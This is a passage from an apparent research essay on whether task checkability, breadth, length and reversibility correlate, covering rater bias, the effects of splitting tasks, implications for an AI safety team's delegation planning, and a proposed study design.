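**One rater for everything.** A shared impression raises the correlation between scores. Suppose each score is the sum of the true value and the rater's overall feeling about the task. If ρ is the true correlation and h is the variance of that feeling divided by the variance of the true values, then

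observed correlation = (ρ + h) / (1 + h).

If breadth and depth were unrelated, an overall impression that varied as much as the true values would produce a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings. The correlation between breadth and depth in the O*NET ratings is 0.78. To raise a true correlation of 0.6 to that level, the impression would need about 0.8 times the variance of the true values, and to raise one of 0.3, it would need about 2.2 times. An impression that varied less than the true values could therefore explain part of the reported correlation, but it would have to vary more than they do to explain most of it.

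Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models score the same tasks, so someone with the separate dimension scores could test for this by correlating one model's verification scores with another model's breadth scores. If that correlation was much lower than the correlation within one model, even after allowing for unreliability, a shared impression would be the likely reason. The test isn't perfect, because models trained on similar text may have similar biases about which work is difficult.

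The way a scale is defined can cause the same inflation, even with several raters. The "scope" scale in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, is supposed to measure breadth and structural complexity. But its third level describes tasks that take at least 30 minutes and its fourth level tasks that take at least an hour, so tasks scored as broad will be longer by definition.

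METR's factor for irreversible mistakes overlaps with length in a less obvious way. A task has this factor if a fairly weak worker would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent, costly mistake in the first half of the work. Suppose such mistakes happen once every 20 hours on average. The chance is then about 5% in the first half of a two-hour task and 22% in the first half of a ten-hour task. Only the longer task has the factor, although an hour of work is equally risky in both.

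Splitting projects into steps can remove a correlation. If all the long projects on a list are hard to check and all the short ones are easy, length correlates with checkability. If the team then cuts every project into one-hour steps, length no longer varies, so it can't correlate with anything.

Splitting can also create a correlation, for example if a team splits only its checkable projects because their tests mark convenient places to stop.

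| Project | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, 10 hours | 1 task of 10 hours | 10 tasks of 1 hour |
| Checkable, 100 hours | 1 task of 100 hours | 10 tasks of 10 hours |
| Hard to check, 10 hours | 1 task of 10 hours | 1 task of 10 hours |
| Hard to check, 100 hours | 1 task of 100 hours | 1 task of 100 hours |

The correlation between being hard to check and the logarithm of length rises from zero before the split to 0.50 after it, although the work hasn't changed. The checkable projects also now account for 20 of the 22 tasks in the sample.

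Grouping affects real data too. In *Beyond Context Length*, the correlation between the scope of the evidence and its dispersion was 0.55 across all questions. It fell to 0.45 when the researchers subtracted each task's average, which leaves only differences between questions within each of the 17 tasks.

### What the answer would mean for a safety team

The next table shows how much the strength of the correlation matters for a list of 200 tasks, assuming that each score follows a bell curve and every pair of scores has the same correlation. A task counts as favourable on a scale if it falls in the more checkable half, the narrower half or the half that requires less autonomy.

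| Correlation between each pair | Favourable on all three | Unfavourable on exactly one | Checkable, but broad and high in required autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 69 | 31 | 10 |

If the correlations were strong, the team could do a first sort by rating only checkability, since they could usually guess the other two scores from it. A narrow, closely supervised system could do more of the listed tasks than if the properties were independent, but most of the remaining tasks would be difficult in several ways. Giving the system more freedom would then let it do few additional tasks, since many that need autonomy would also be hard to check. Few tasks would be checkable yet broad and high in required autonomy, so the team would rarely be able to give a capable agent months of work in several fields and still check the results easily.

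If the correlations were weak, 60 to 75 tasks would each have only one obstacle, which would differ from task to task. The team could write tests for some, bring in a second specialist system for others and add checkpoints to the rest. It would need all three scores to know which remedy suits each task.

Even with a correlation of 0.8, 61 of the 200 tasks would have a mix of favourable and unfavourable scores. A single scale might therefore be enough to estimate how much of the list a system could take over, but not to decide whether to give it a particular task. A team also shouldn't use a correlation to infer whether a task includes a rare irreversible step when it can read the task description.

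A combination of properties can also be rare in usage data because people avoid such tasks, even though the tasks exist. In Anthropic's data on tool calls, few clusters were high in both risk and autonomy, but that may be because users avoid giving agents risky work to do alone.

### A study that could decide

A useful study would start with about 200 tasks from the records of several AI safety teams. Benchmarks would be a poor source because they leave out work that nobody can grade. The sample should range from one-hour jobs to year-long projects and include abandoned and rejected projects, since teams may have dropped them because they were hard to check. The researchers would record each task's starting point, deliverable, standard of success, and available tools and environment. They would keep one list of the tasks as the teams assigned them and make a second that splits every project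 by the same rule.

Four separate groups of three raters would each score one property (checkability, breadth, length or reversibility) without seeing the other groups' scores. For the 200 original tasks, this would take 2,400 ratings, or 200 hours at five minutes each. Another three people would score all four properties for a random 50 tasks. Comparing the correlations between properties in their scores with those in the separate groups' scores would show how much a rater's overall impression of a task raises the correlations.

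The researchers would also need to compare the raters' scores with actual work. For 40 finished tasks, two reviewers could independently check the result while the researchers recorded how long they took and whether they agreed. Frequent disagreement would be good evidence that a task rated as checkable isn't. Time records and lists of the specialists consulted could be used to test the scores for length and breadth.

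The analysis should report the raw correlations, the reliability of each score and the correlations corrected for unreliability. It should also separate differences between projects from differences between steps of one project. With 200 unrelated tasks, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60, which is narrow enough to distinguish weak correlations from strong ones, but not 0.5 from 0.55. Correcting for unreliability, or including many tasks from the same project, would widen the interval. The researchers should also count the tasks in each of the eight combinations, because one could be empty even if the overall correlation is moderate.

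Before collecting data, the researchers should decide what result would change the team's practice. For example, they might use a single scale for rough planning if every corrected correlation is above 0.8, and keep all three scores otherwise.

None of this would show what happens when a team changes a task, so the study also needs an experiment. The researchers could take 30 tasks and make several versions of each. One version would add intermediate tests, another would add a requirement from a different field, and a third would add extra dependent steps. Reviewers would then check work on each version without knowing what had changed, and experienced staff would estimate each version's hand-off length.

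Task generators could make some of these versions. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a generator that chooses a task's structure separately from the kinds of reasoning the task requires. For each kind of reasoning, the system tests whether the finished task requires it, and revises the task or chooses again if it doesn't. The human researchers would need a similar test, because adding a legal requirement to a programming task doesn't make the task broader if the programmer can ignore that requirement and still pass.
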